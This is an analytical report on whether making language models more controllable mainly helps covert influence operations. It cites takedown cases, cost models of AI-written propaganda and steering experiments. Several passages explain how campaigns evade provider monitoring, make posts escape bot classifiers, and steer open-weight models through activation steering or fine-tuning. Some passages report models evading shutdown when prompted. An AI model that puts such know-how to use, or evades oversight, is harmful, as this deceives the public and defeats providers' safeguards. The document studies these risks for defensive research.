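# Does making AI models easier to control mainly help influence operations?

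## The question and the terms it uses

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. From mid-2025, LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, ran one through about 70 fabricated news websites, which carried at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the agency used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write or rewrite the articles, and always asked for the same machine-readable format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article so that it could publish the results automatically.

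That pipeline only works with a model that follows instructions reliably. If one article in ten had come back in the wrong format, someone would have had to fix those articles by hand. An online shop that turns its stock list into product descriptions needs the same reliability, so researchers who improve it help both the shop and LKM. Much of the difficulty in deciding whether their work mainly helps influence operations comes from the wording of the question, especially the word "mainly".

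### Who instructs the model

A provider is a company that trains a model and offers access to it, such as Anthropic for Claude or OpenAI for ChatGPT. An operator sets a model up and instructs it for a purpose, and a user exchanges messages with it. Someone who opens ChatGPT and types a request is both operator and user. When someone builds a product on a model, the operator and the users are different people, as in a romance scam described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The scammers, very likely in Cambodia, were the operator because they instructed a chatbot to pose as a flirtatious receptionist, and the Indonesian men who wrote to it were the users.

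A threat actor, or "actor", is a person or group running an influence operation, though security teams also use the term for hackers and fraudsters. A takedown report is a provider's or platform's published account of a campaign it found and removed.

Takedown reports often call a campaign's own staff "operators". OpenAI, for instance, described a Chinese effort with hundreds of "human operators", and Anthropic wrote of a pro-government "operator" in Kenya. In this report, "operator" always means the party instructing a model, and "staff" means the people who work for a campaign.

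### Controllability, capability and the public good

Controllability is how reliably a model does what the party instructing it wants. Many papers call it steerability. It ranges from producing exactly fifty posts when asked for fifty to holding a political line for months. One actor whom Anthropic linked to United Arab Emirates officials used a doctrine file to give Claude the same mission, against the Muslim Brotherhood, across hundreds of sessions.

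Capability is what a model can do. A model might write excellent Bengali but ignore length limits, or follow the limits but write bad Bengali. Campaigns want both capability and controllability at a low price, so showing that a campaign gained from AI does not show that it gained from controllability. Anthropic judged that Russian state-media workers using Claude reached an output that would normally take a whole editorial team, but fluency, speed and price may explain most of that. These factors also depend on one another, since strict formatting is useless if the model cannot write the language, so any division of the credit is partly arbitrary.

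Neither property guarantees that a model serves the people its output affects. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking actor asked Claude to name real individuals as militants to draw security action against them, and Claude refused, meaning it declined to carry out the request. The actor had failed to control the model, but Anthropic's control had worked, because providers train models both to follow instructions and to decline some of them. This happens in post-training, the stage after a model's first large pass over text.

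It therefore always matters whose control is meant. Authorised steering is control by parties the provider permits, for purposes it permits. Unauthorised steering draws out behaviour the provider forbids. Giving the provider better control can make a model harder for a threat actor to use, but it does little about requests that look innocent individually. A request for a fixed format and four links contains nothing that identifies it as propaganda, and LKM's purpose showed mainly in the pattern of its requests and where the articles went.

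### What counts as an influence operation

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "influence operation". One contribution to *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (Smith, Bateman and Jackson, 2022), a collection of advice from people who do this work, lists the lack of agreed definitions among the field's common pitfalls. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines influence operations by deception, meaning that the people behind the campaign hide who they are or what they intend. In Anthropic's slightly looser definition, concealment is typical but not strictly necessary. A paper from the Atlantic Council (2021) defined geopolitical influence operations by state backing, with no mention of secrecy.

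The choice of definition affects which operations are counted. The Atlantic Council's definition excludes LKM, because Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed it, but includes a state broadcaster working under its own name. Secrecy is the more useful test here, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on it, and their reports supply much of the evidence on AI use.

On that test, open state media are propaganda but not an influence operation. An advertisement that names its sponsor is not one either, nor is a party canvassing under its own name. All of these try to change minds, but the audience can see who is behind them. An influence operation hides the sender behind an invented newspaper or a crowd of invented citizens. The message need not be false. In June 2026 OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably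 in China, that generated comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI called the debate itself legitimate, and an American with a high bill could honestly post the same complaint.

Rybar falls on the border between open propaganda and covert influence operations. It is a Russian network that publishes openly under its own brand, and its main Telegram channel has some 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts used to write and translate posts for the branded channels. The main account was also used to produce batches of English comments, which then appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared link to Rybar. The same ChatGPT account therefore produced both open propaganda and covert comments.

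### The Breakout Scale

Both providers rate how far a campaign travelled on a scale that Ben Nimmo devised when he was director of investigations at Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, wanted a measure that investigators could apply at once, from posts anyone can observe, without knowing what the campaign was trying to achieve. It has six categories:

- Category One: the campaign stays in one community on one platform. Anthropic put here a Kenyan campaign that produced political tweets in batches of fifty.
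- Category Two: it spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform. Anthropic rated LKM's network a Two.
- Category Three: it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- Category Four: it leaves social media and mainstream media amplify it.
- Category Five: high-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it.
- Category Six: it triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

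A higher category does not always mean a bigger audience. OpenAI rated the Rybar-linked campaign a high Three, although one of its tweets drew more than 150,000 views. It gave a low Four to a campaign defending a Russian man arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. That campaign's Facebook posts typically drew single-digit engagement, but some of its articles had appeared on regional news sites, which is enough for a Four. Similarly, a post that almost nobody reads could count as a Six if it called for violence.

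The raters also differ in how they apply the lower categories. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* described Category Two as activity on multiple platforms without breakout into authentic communities. Anthropic later gave a Three to a fake-news operation in Bangladesh. The operation's videos had appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic reported no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that carried them. That looks like a Two under OpenAI's description, so small differences between different companies' ratings probably mean little.

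The scale also leaves out persuasion by design. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents it as a way to assess impact without measuring whether the targets changed their behaviour. Spread is a reasonable proxy for impact when a campaign is meant to go viral, but *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that the scale fails for campaigns that don't need wide exposure. This criticism fits one of Anthropic's cases well, in which actors linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude imitate a real activist on Telegram and hold live conversations with his contacts. Anthropic rated the operation a Two, but that rating doesn't measure how the conversations affected those contacts.

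### What "mainly" could mean

"Controllability mainly helps influence operations" could be about use, advantage or harm, and any one of these three claims could be true while the other two are false.

As a claim about use, it means that influence campaigns account for most of the use of controllability. To test it, a researcher would need a representative sample of everything people ask models to do, with the covert political work labeled. Takedown reports don't provide that. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks that the company disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025, but the figure includes scams and hacking, and the report gives no total for overall use to compare it with. Labeling the sample would also be difficult. The Kenyan actor who produced political tweets used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands,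 so a classifier that saw only the prompts' structure could not tell the two jobs apart.

The claim about advantage is that campaigns gain more from controllability than others do. Testing it requires measuring uplift, which is how much more an actor can do with a tool than without it. Anthropic explains uplift both as a boost in capability and as the extra harm done with AI. These differ because a campaign may triple its output without persuading anyone. A good test would give comparable teams one of two equally skilled models, one of which follows instructions more reliably, and measure how much more the teams with that model get done. Some teams would run mock campaigns and others would do ordinary work, such as translation or customer service. The test would use a less obedient model as the baseline because research on controllability moves users from such a model to a more obedient one.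 A comparison with having no AI at all would attribute everything a model does to controllability.

The claim about harm is that controllability does more damage through campaigns than it does good elsewhere. This can hold even if campaigns are a tiny share of use. Let *p* be the share of uses that belong to campaigns, *h* the average extra harm that better controllability does in each of those, and *b* the average extra benefit in each of the rest. Harm then exceeds benefit when

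*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *b*.

If *p* were one in ten thousand, a figure invented for illustration, the average campaign use would have to do 9,999 times as much harm as the average other use does good. That ratio is large, but not absurd if a single campaign could swing an election and most other uses save someone a few minutes.

The difficult term to measure is *h*. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from a French business school's think tank, argues that the only rigorous measure of influence is a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the campaign. Measuring views, networks and narratives helps build that estimate, but hardly anyone has the data to complete it. Wanless (2020), in *On Disinformation*, observed that effects are hard to measure even when a campaign has been exposed. Even with perfect data, somebody would still have to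 judge how many saved hours make up for a distorted vote, which can't be settled by experiment.

### How providers make takedown reports

An investigation may begin with the provider's own automated detection or with a tip. A research group that tracks the Wagner mercenary company pointed Anthropic to the operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about the Kenyan actor. OpenAI began investigating a campaign aimed at African readers after a lead from Meta. OpenAI has a dedicated team of analysts, investigators and security engineers for these investigations.

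Unlike outsiders, investigators can read the actor's conversations with the model, including the prompts, the model's outputs and any documents the actor pasted in. These conversations often reveal more than the actor intended. Iranian propagandists who hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers repeatedly named their institutions and roles while talking to Claude. The investigators then search the open internet for the model's text. OpenAI matched six tweets from one batch of seven to six different X accounts. The provider then bans the actor's accounts on its own service, usually shares its findings with other companies, and writes up some of the cases.

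An AI provider sees a campaign being planned and written, before a social media company has anything to look at. Anthropic says its own view ends once the operation goes live. After that, it depends on public searches, other companies' data and the actor's own claims. Those claims can be worthless. A dashboard from a Malaysian election-manipulation platform showed figures in the millions for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify them. Public searches can also miss evidence. OpenAI called its evidence on a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi "likely incomplete" because, according to the actor, platforms had removed almost 200 of its social media accounts within days.

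A campaign can appear in a takedown report even if AI did not write its material. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers a Russian-run research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that much of what the centre published appeared to be original work by local employees, who apparently did not know that they were working for Russians.

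The published cases are a poor sample of AI-assisted campaigns, biased in different directions. Careless actors, such as those who tell the model where they work, are more likely to be caught. Early detection also lowers measured reach, because a campaign that loses its account before launch has no chance to find an audience. The cases chosen for publication tend to be the more elaborate ones. Anthropic wrote that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel. Both companies are also describing their own products and have an obvious interest in showing that their safeguards catch people.

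The largest gap is activity that never passes through the provider. One actor in OpenAI's February 2026 report asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini, so OpenAI saw only part of the job. The Chinese effort with hundreds of staff used DeepSeek and Qwen, open-weight models that anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. OpenAI learned of this because a man pasted status reports on the work into ChatGPT while editing them.

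## The argument that control helps whoever holds it

Even without takedown reports, there is a simple argument that research on controllability helps influence operations:

1. Research on controllability makes models carry out instructions more reliably.
2. Threat actors are among the people who give models instructions.
3. Unreliable output was a real cost to them.
4. Providers cannot keep them out.
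5. So the research gives them uplift.

The argument works just as well if you replace "threat actors" with "translators", "online shops" or almost any other group. So even if every premise is true, it only shows that controllability helps influence campaigns too. To show that controllability mainly helps them, the argument needs another premise, either that campaigns gain more than other users do or that the extra harm they do as a result outweighs everyone else's benefit.

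### Does the research make models more obedient?

OpenAI accepted the first premise early on. Its *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that score well. The paper warned that a model that better follows its users' intentions is also easier to misuse, for example to write convincing misinformation. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), which improves instruction-following by adding constraints to training prompts, similarly warns that its method doesn't account for what the constraints are for, so it can strengthen compliance with harmful instructions as easily as with harmless ones.

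The best reply is that "controllability research" covers several kinds of work, and some of it never reaches a threat actor. *AI Steerability 360*, a software toolkit from IBM (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), sorts the methods by where they act: on the prompt, the model's weights, its internal states while it runs, or the way it picks its output words. Most people who use a hosted model can only change the prompt. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* that fine-tuning requires a provider that offers it, and that changing the internal states requires access that only the developer has unless the weights are public. A better method of activation steering, which alters those internal states, therefore doesn't help an actor typing into ChatGPT unless OpenAI builds it into the product. Research on robustness may even hinder such an actor,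 since it aims to keep a model's behaviour stable against prompts designed to change it.

I think the premise is true of instruction-following training, which benefits every customer of a hosted model, but much weaker for the rest of the field.

Researchers who work on steering rarely dispute that their methods could be misused. The risks listed in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) include greater persuasive power and text tailored to an ideological goal without disclosure. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), a study of where models get their political leanings, mentions automated propaganda at scale. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), on controlling several traits at once, says that better controllability doesn't inherently mean better safety. But these are short ethics statements about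 what could happen, and they include no measurements of misuse. Miehling and colleagues make the strongest claim, that people already exploit such mechanisms "in the wild", but they give no examples. The statements are good evidence that researchers take the risk seriously, but they give almost no indication of how large it is.

### Who gives the instructions?

The second premise is no longer in doubt, but it was still a forecast in January 2023. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), researchers at OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown, wrote in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* that they expected language models to become easier to use, more reliable and cheaper to apply. They listed training models "to better follow instructions" among the likely causes. They predicted that lower costs would attract more propagandists, that firms selling propaganda would gain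 an advantage, and that campaigns would try new tactics such as one-on-one chatbots.

Some of these predictions have held up well. LKM, the French advertising agency, is the kind of firm they had in mind, and the actors who had Claude imitate an activist on Telegram were using something close to the chatbot tactic. Their forecast that propaganda would become harder to discover looks half right. Pasting the same text into many accounts used to expose campaigns, and a model can vary the wording with no extra effort. However, a campaign that uses a hosted model also gives its prompts to a company that may investigate it, a weakness that campaigns with human writers never had. The prediction that there would be more propagandists is the hardest to check, because nobody has a reliable count from before or after.

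### What did unreliable output cost?

Goldstein and colleagues reasoned that if a model makes errors, a propagandist must either accept them or pay someone to check the drafts. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, put numbers on this. Let *w* be a writer's hourly wage and *L* the number of posts the writer can produce in an hour, so that a post written by hand costs *w*/*L*. Now suppose the writer uses a model and checks its drafts instead. Let *α* be how many times faster it is to generate and check a draft than to write a post, *c* the cost of running the model for one draft, and *p* the share of drafts that are usable. A usable post then costs

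(*w*/(*αL*) + *c*) / *p*.

Since *c* is tiny, using the model saves money roughly when *α* is greater than 1/*p*. If checking a draft is five times faster than writing one, using the model breaks even when about one draft in five is usable.

Musser took wages and workloads mostly from reporting on Russian troll farms, including one that expected staff to write 200 comments per shift. The resulting ranges were wide, at $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, 5 to 25 posts an hour, and a speed-up of 2 to 10 times. Across 10,000 random draws from these ranges, an actor would break even, on average, if only 25% of the model's outputs were usable. At 75%, the actor would save about $3 million over ten million tweets.

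Putting the midpoints of Musser's ranges into the formula shows how much each step in reliability is worth:

| How the campaign produces posts | Cost per usable post |
| --- | --- |
| A person writes them | 36 cents |
| A person checks drafts, 25% usable | 28 cents |
| A person checks drafts, 60% usable | 12 cents |
| A person checks drafts, 95% usable | 7 cents |
| The model writes and nobody checks | about 1 cent |

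Replacing handwritten posts with a mediocre model, with 60% of drafts usable, saves about 25 cents per post. Raising the usable share from 60% to 95% saves only another 4 cents or so. The next big saving comes from no longer paying someone to check the drafts, which makes sense only when the model almost never fails or nobody minds the failures. LKM wanted this kind of saving when it demanded exact formats so that it could publish automatically. I think the best argument for the third premise is that the value of reliability is concentrated at levels high enough for a campaign to stop reading its own output.

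One reply is that some campaigns don't need reliable output, because incoherent tweets are enough to flood a topic with noise. Another is that writing may be a small part of a campaign's budget. Musser notes that maintaining a large stock of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content.

But failures can also harm a covert campaign more than an honest business. Musser mentions networks of Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because nobody had read it first. This mistake would embarrass a shop, but it exposes a network of invented citizens as fake. On the other hand, a campaign can tolerate factual errors that would ruin a medical leaflet. Because reliability matters more to campaigns in some ways and less in others, we can't tell from theory alone whether they gain more from it than other users do, as they would have to if control mainly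 helped influence operations.

### Can providers keep threat actors out?

Goldstein and colleagues doubted that restricting access to a model would keep influence operations from using it, because political actors increasingly hire marketing firms, and a provider will usually give a marketing firm access for its legitimate work. Musser instead asked how good monitoring would have to be to make the model not worth using.

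In Musser's model, the provider bans an account each time it catches the actor, who then loses between half an hour and two hours of staff time getting back in. If the provider catches fewer than about one output in a thousand, the actor is barely affected. Suppose the hosted model gives usable drafts 75% of the time and the only alternative is writing by hand. The provider would then have to catch about 4% of outputs (0.9% to 12%, depending on the assumptions) to remove the actor's incentive to use the model.

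An open-weight alternative limits the cost that monitoring a hosted model can impose on an influence operation. If both models produce usable drafts more than half the time and the open one does 90% as well as the hosted one, even ideal monitoring costs the operation less than $250,000 over ten million tweets, because it would switch to the open model if monitoring cost more.

But a ban can set an operation back by far more than an afternoon of staff time. Providers usually share what they find with other companies, which may then remove social media accounts that took months to build. Musser's penalty leaves out the loss of those accounts, so the model probably understates the damage from getting caught. "Providers cannot keep them out" is true if it means that providers can't keep everyone out, but it's too strong if it means that they can't make the work more expensive. Judging how often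 they have done so requires looking at the record of refusals and bans.

### The same methods let a provider say no

The main counter-argument is that the same techniques that train a model to follow instructions can also train it to refuse harmful ones. In RLHF, a model learns to give the answers that raters prefer. Raters can favor answers that carry out most requests but favor a refusal when the request is to invent a hundred angry voters, and the model learns to respond accordingly. A model without this training mostly continues text, and a provider can't rely on it to obey or to refuse.

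*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) reports a test of the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on prompts that encouraged behaviour such as evading shutdown. The model never refused before instruction training and refused about 13% of the time after it, so the refusals appeared with the same training that made the model follow instructions. This is only a small illustration, because the refusal rate was low and the test did not involve propaganda.

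In Musser's terms, obedience training raises *p*, the usable share, for everyone, while refusal training lowers it for requests the provider has taught the model to reject. Halting controllability research because it helps propagandists would therefore also halt research on how to stop them. Alpay and Alpay (2025) write in *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models* that controllability lets developers ensure that a model refuses harmful requests, and that the same techniques can produce disinformation.

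I find this reply convincing as an objection to the claim that controllability helps only propagandists, but it has weak points. Refusals do little about requests that look innocent, as LKM's did. They can also remove the advantage a model gives a campaign, but they can't leave the campaign worse off than if the model had never existed, unless the provider's investigation also exposes the campaign's accounts.

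The reply also depends on the provider meaning well. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that alignment methods can serve any purpose, so a malicious party that defines the values can use the same safeguards for censorship and manipulation. A state that trains its own model can be both provider and propagandist, teaching the model to refuse to criticize the government and to write praise of it on demand.

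### Why the limit weakens when the weights are public

Hoscilowicz separates authorised from unauthorised steering and points out that safety needs the first to work well, while security needs the second to work badly. However, both often use the same mechanism. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a way to make a model more resistant to a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around its refusals) by pushing its internal states in a particular direction. According to the paper, pushing in the opposite direction may make the model less safe.

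The provider of a hosted model can let people use it without giving them full control over it. Someone running an influence operation can send prompts and get text back, but can't access the weights or internal states. Jailbreaks still work sometimes, so this protection is imperfect, but the provider can watch the requests, retrain the model when it discovers a new jailbreak, and close the account.

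Releasing an open-weight model is the last step the provider controls. After that, the actor can steer the model at all four places where steering can act and can do a final round of training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite research showing that a tiny amount of further fine-tuning can overwrite what earlier training taught. The actor can also use every improvement in fine-tuning or activation steering, including methods that someone typing into ChatGPT can't use. For open models, this strengthens the first premise and weakens the provider's reply.

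Hoscilowicz discusses some possible fixes. A developer could delete a dangerous ability from the model, release the model in an encrypted form that people can run but not modify, or train it so that tampering breaks it. Encrypted execution is currently far too slow for large models, and Hoscilowicz considers tamper-resistance a deterrent rather than a real defence. Deletion might make sense for the ability to synthesise a particular weapon, but I don't see how it could work for propaganda, because writing an angry comment about electricity bills takes the same ability whether the person behind it is a real customer or a paid impostor.

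Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a broader trade-off between misalignment and misuse. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those of the people in charge, may act against humanity, while an aligned one does what those people want, even if they want something terrible. They are writing about catastrophes caused by future systems that outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work, but they say the same trade-off might exist for current systems, with less severe risks. They think many current alignment techniques increase the risk of misuse because the techniques make a model predictable and useful to whoever applies them, and many different parties can apply them. They don't think alignment increases misuse by definition, since a system that served the interests of everyone affected would have no outsiders to harm. For influence campaigns, I think their argument supports a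 claim about who can use which technique on which model, not about controllability in general.

### Would campaigns have gained anyway?

Research helps a campaign only if the campaign would have done worse without it. If another lab would have published the same method three months later, the campaign gains three extra months to use the method.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, used this kind of reasoning to defend his early work on RLHF at OpenAI. He was answering people who thought RLHF had sped up dangerous AI by making models more profitable, but the argument also applies to propaganda. He thought that others would have developed RLHF eventually, and that training a model on examples of good answers worked nearly as well. A critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3, which most people had never used, and ChatGPT, which became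 the most successful AI product of its time.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) says that the risks of its method already exist with simpler methods, but that stronger control may amplify them. The uplift from that paper is the difference between the new method and the simpler ones, which could be quite small. The field as a whole is harder to excuse this way, because even if someone else would have done any one researcher's work, that doesn't mean the work would have been done without all of them.

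### An invented example

In an invented example, a campaign has a model write 1,000 drafts a day, and its staff throw away the ones they can't use. They keep 600 of the old model's drafts. A more controllable model raises that to 950, which is 58% more posts from the same number of drafts.

The benefit depends on where the views come from. If every post draws 20 views, perhaps because the campaign replies to strangers under popular accounts, daily views also grow by 58%, from 12,000 to 19,000.

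But suppose the views come from the accounts' followers, who view the campaign's posts 12,000 times a day in total, however many it publishes. The extra 350 posts then add no views, and the average post drops from 20 views to fewer than 13. The campaign does save labour, because it can now get its old 600 posts from 632 drafts instead of 1,000. At the midpoint of Musser's ranges, one person checks 90 drafts an hour, so checking takes 7 hours a day instead of 11, which saves about $22 in wages.

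So the same improvement in the model could mean 58% more views or $22 a day. Most real campaigns will fall between these extremes, and the reach investigators have observed is better evidence than either one.

### Separating control from fluency, translation and price

The example also assumes, without justification, that controllability caused the whole improvement. Musser's *p* counts usable drafts regardless of why the others failed. Some might ignore the requested length or contradict the campaign's line, others might be in clumsy Bengali, and a few might be refusals.

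Suppose 250 of the 350 drafts the new model made usable had previously failed because of bad language, and the other 100 because the old model ignored instructions. Controllability then adds 100 posts to the original 600, a gain of 17% instead of 58%. If some drafts had both faults, the gain can't be divided cleanly between better language and better control, because fixing either fault alone would have left those drafts unusable.

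Comparing a campaign before and after it adopts a new model doesn't isolate the effect of easier control, because the new model may also be cheaper or better at translation. If it costs half as much, the campaign may generate twice as many drafts and publish far more, even if the model is no more obedient than the old one. Better translation can matter even more, since it may let the campaign enter a country where it had no staff who knew the language.

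The argument over ChatGPT shows how hard it is to separate the effect of RLHF from other causes afterwards. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it used a chat format, it was easy to access, and the public hadn't noticed how good the underlying models already were. His critic attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, and later pointed to Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that behaved badly and, he believed, had been trained without RLHF. But Sydney also searched the web, which gave users another way to manipulate it, so that comparison didn't isolate the effect of RLHF either. The two never settled the question, even though ChatGPT was one of the most closely watched products in the world, and outsiders studying a covert campaign have much less evidence to work with.

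The test described earlier, in which teams work with equally skilled models, would separate the effects, but researchers would have to build the models. They could train two versions of one base model on the same texts in the same languages, and give only one version extra training in following instructions. They would need to confirm that both versions write and translate equally well, charge the same price for both, and give both the same rules about what to refuse. They could then repeat the process with a stronger base model, for four models in total.

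Comparing the two versions of one base model would measure the effect of controllability, and comparing the same version across the two base models would measure the effect of capability. If the extra training helped much more on the stronger model, the effect of controllability would depend on capability, and a single percentage for it would be misleading.

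## Experiments on how far models can be steered

Suppose an actor wants a model to write as an angry pensioner, praise one minister and stay under 280 characters. The actor could write instructions, choose a model whose provider has trained it to follow instructions, fine-tune a model on examples, or alter a model's internal states while it runs. Someone with an ordinary ChatGPT account can only write instructions, but benefits from OpenAI having trained the model to follow them. The experiments suggest that written instructions and this training together give most of the available control.

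### Written instructions

Anyone with an account can type a request. An operator who builds a product on a model can also write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Most providers let any paying customer write one.

A one-sentence system prompt can reverse the political views a model expresses. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models what they thought of the restriction in each of 144 scenarios where a government limits a right, such as freedom of assembly. GPT-4.1 rated the written answers from 1 (strongly against the restriction) to 5 (strongly in favour). One system prompt told the model it was a staunch defender of individual rights, and another that it was a staunch defender of government authority. In English, switching between the two moved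 the average rating by 3.10 points out of a possible 4.

The models differed widely in how much a system prompt changed their ratings. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, averaged 2.27 with no system prompt, the second-lowest rating of all, but almost 5 when prompted to act as a defender of government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged only 2.4 with the same prompt. A model's default views are therefore a poor guide to how easily an actor could change them.

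Samway and colleagues compared the effect of the prompts in three languages and found that models were, on average, easier to steer in English than in Romanian or Chinese. Claude, however, was hardest to steer in English, perhaps because its safety training transfers imperfectly to other languages. Language also affected some models' output without any steering. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score rose from 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi, so a campaign might get a more pro-government text just by changing the language.

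Rating errors can't explain shifts this large, since two human raters came within one point of each other on 95% of sampled answers. But each answer stood alone, and the prompts stated the desired attitude. A campaign needs the same attitude across hundreds of posts on different subjects, which is harder.

### Training on instructions

Only someone who can change a model's weights can train it to follow instructions, usually with example answers and then RLHF, but this training also helps everyone who later prompts the model.

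Hoscilowicz tested how much a short passage could control the behaviour of Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each of the 76 scenarios ended with a passage that either encouraged misbehaviour, such as evading shutdown, or forbade it. Another model judged the responses, and the difference between the two conditions measured the passage's effect.

| Version of Qwen3 | Misbehaved when encouraged | Misbehaved when forbidden | Gap, in points |
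| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, before instruction training | 65.9% | 23.5% | 42.4 |
| 4B, after | 71.8% | 4.2% | 67.6 |
| 30B, before instruction training | 60.0% | 25.4% | 34.7 |
| 30B, after | 81.7% | 2.8% | 78.9 |

This is close to the comparison of two versions of one base model that would separate controllability from capability. The training added 25 points to the gap for the smaller model and 44 for the larger one, as you would expect if controllability mattered more in a more capable model. But with only 76 scenarios, the difference between 25 and 44 could easily be chance. Alibaba's training also changed more than how well the models follow instructions, and the scenarios had nothing to do with propaganda. The safest conclusion is that instruction training makes written instructions, good or bad, affect a model's behavior far more.

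### Fine-tuning on a small dataset

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a relatively small set of examples, so that it produces similar text without needing instructions each time. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, but a provider that sells fine-tuning as a service can inspect a customer's examples.

The most obvious use of fine-tuning in a campaign is to make posts sound human, because ordinary chatbots don't write like people on social media. *When Detection Fails* (2025) found that models without fine-tuning wrote tweets that were too long and repetitive, used too many hashtags, and rarely mentioned other accounts or included links. Fine-tuned models came closer to human tweets on almost every measure. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) also found that fine-tuning beat prompting on every measure of similarity to human posts, but that classifiers could still tell generated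 posts from human ones, especially by comparing whole clusters of posts.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) got a less favourable result in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They had nine open-weight models imitate real users of X, Reddit and Bluesky in one-sentence replies, then trained a classifier to tell the imitations from human replies. Examples of a user's writing made the imitations slightly harder to detect, while persona descriptions and fine-tuning did not help or made them easier to detect. Even against the best imitation methods, the classifier was right 70–80% of the time. They tested fine-tuning with prompts that already contained examples and background, which left less room for improvement and may be one reason for the disagreement.

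In this study, models trained to follow instructions imitated people worse than the same models without that training. Choosing the least detectable of 20 candidate replies also moved the meaning further from what the real user had written. A model that follows instructions is useful for many parts of an influence campaign, but the training may also make its fake citizens less convincing. Most of the models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, although the one 70-billion-parameter model did no better.

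The classifier's 75% accuracy was measured on equal numbers of human and AI replies. On a real platform most replies come from people, so picking out a campaign's replies would be harder than that figure suggests. If a campaign wrote 10 of 1,000 replies, a classifier that was right 75% of the time would catch 7 or 8 of them and wrongly flag about 248 human ones. Hundreds of posts from one network give an investigator much more evidence than a single reply does.

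### Activation steering

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, which is a word or part of a word. These numbers are the model's internal states, or activations. Activation steering changes them directly, which an actor can normally do only with an open-weight model. In contrastive activation addition (CAA), one of the simplest versions, a researcher takes these steps:

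1. Collect pairs of answers to the same questions, one showing a trait and the other showing its opposite.
2. Run the model on both answers and record the activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the second set from the first and average the differences.
4. Add a multiple of that average to the activations whenever the model writes.

The formulas are

*v* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*h*ᵢ⁺ − *h*ᵢ⁻)

*x*′ = *x* + *m* × *v*

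Here *N* is the number of pairs, *h*ᵢ⁺ and *h*ᵢ⁻ are the activations for the two answers in pair *i*, and Σ sums the differences over all pairs. The steering vector is *v*. While the model runs, *x* is its activation at the chosen layer, *m* is the steering strength, and *x*′ is the activation after the change. A negative *m* steers the model away from the trait. If the activations had only two numbers and the average difference were (2, −1), steering with *m* = 0.5 would add (1, −0.5) at each step.

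*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when steered with CAA. It tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal. Steering each behaviour in two directions gave 56 cases. For each case, Raj chose the strongest steering that appeared to keep the loss of accuracy on three general tests within a permitted limit, then checked that setting on new questions.

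| Permitted loss of accuracy | Cases where any steering looked acceptable | Cases that held up on new questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

On new questions, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12 percentage points, almost exactly as much as on the questions used to choose the settings. The damage to other abilities was harder to predict. At the 3-point setting, accuracy on school mathematics, which was not among the three general tests, fell by an average of 10 points, although that test had only 64 questions.

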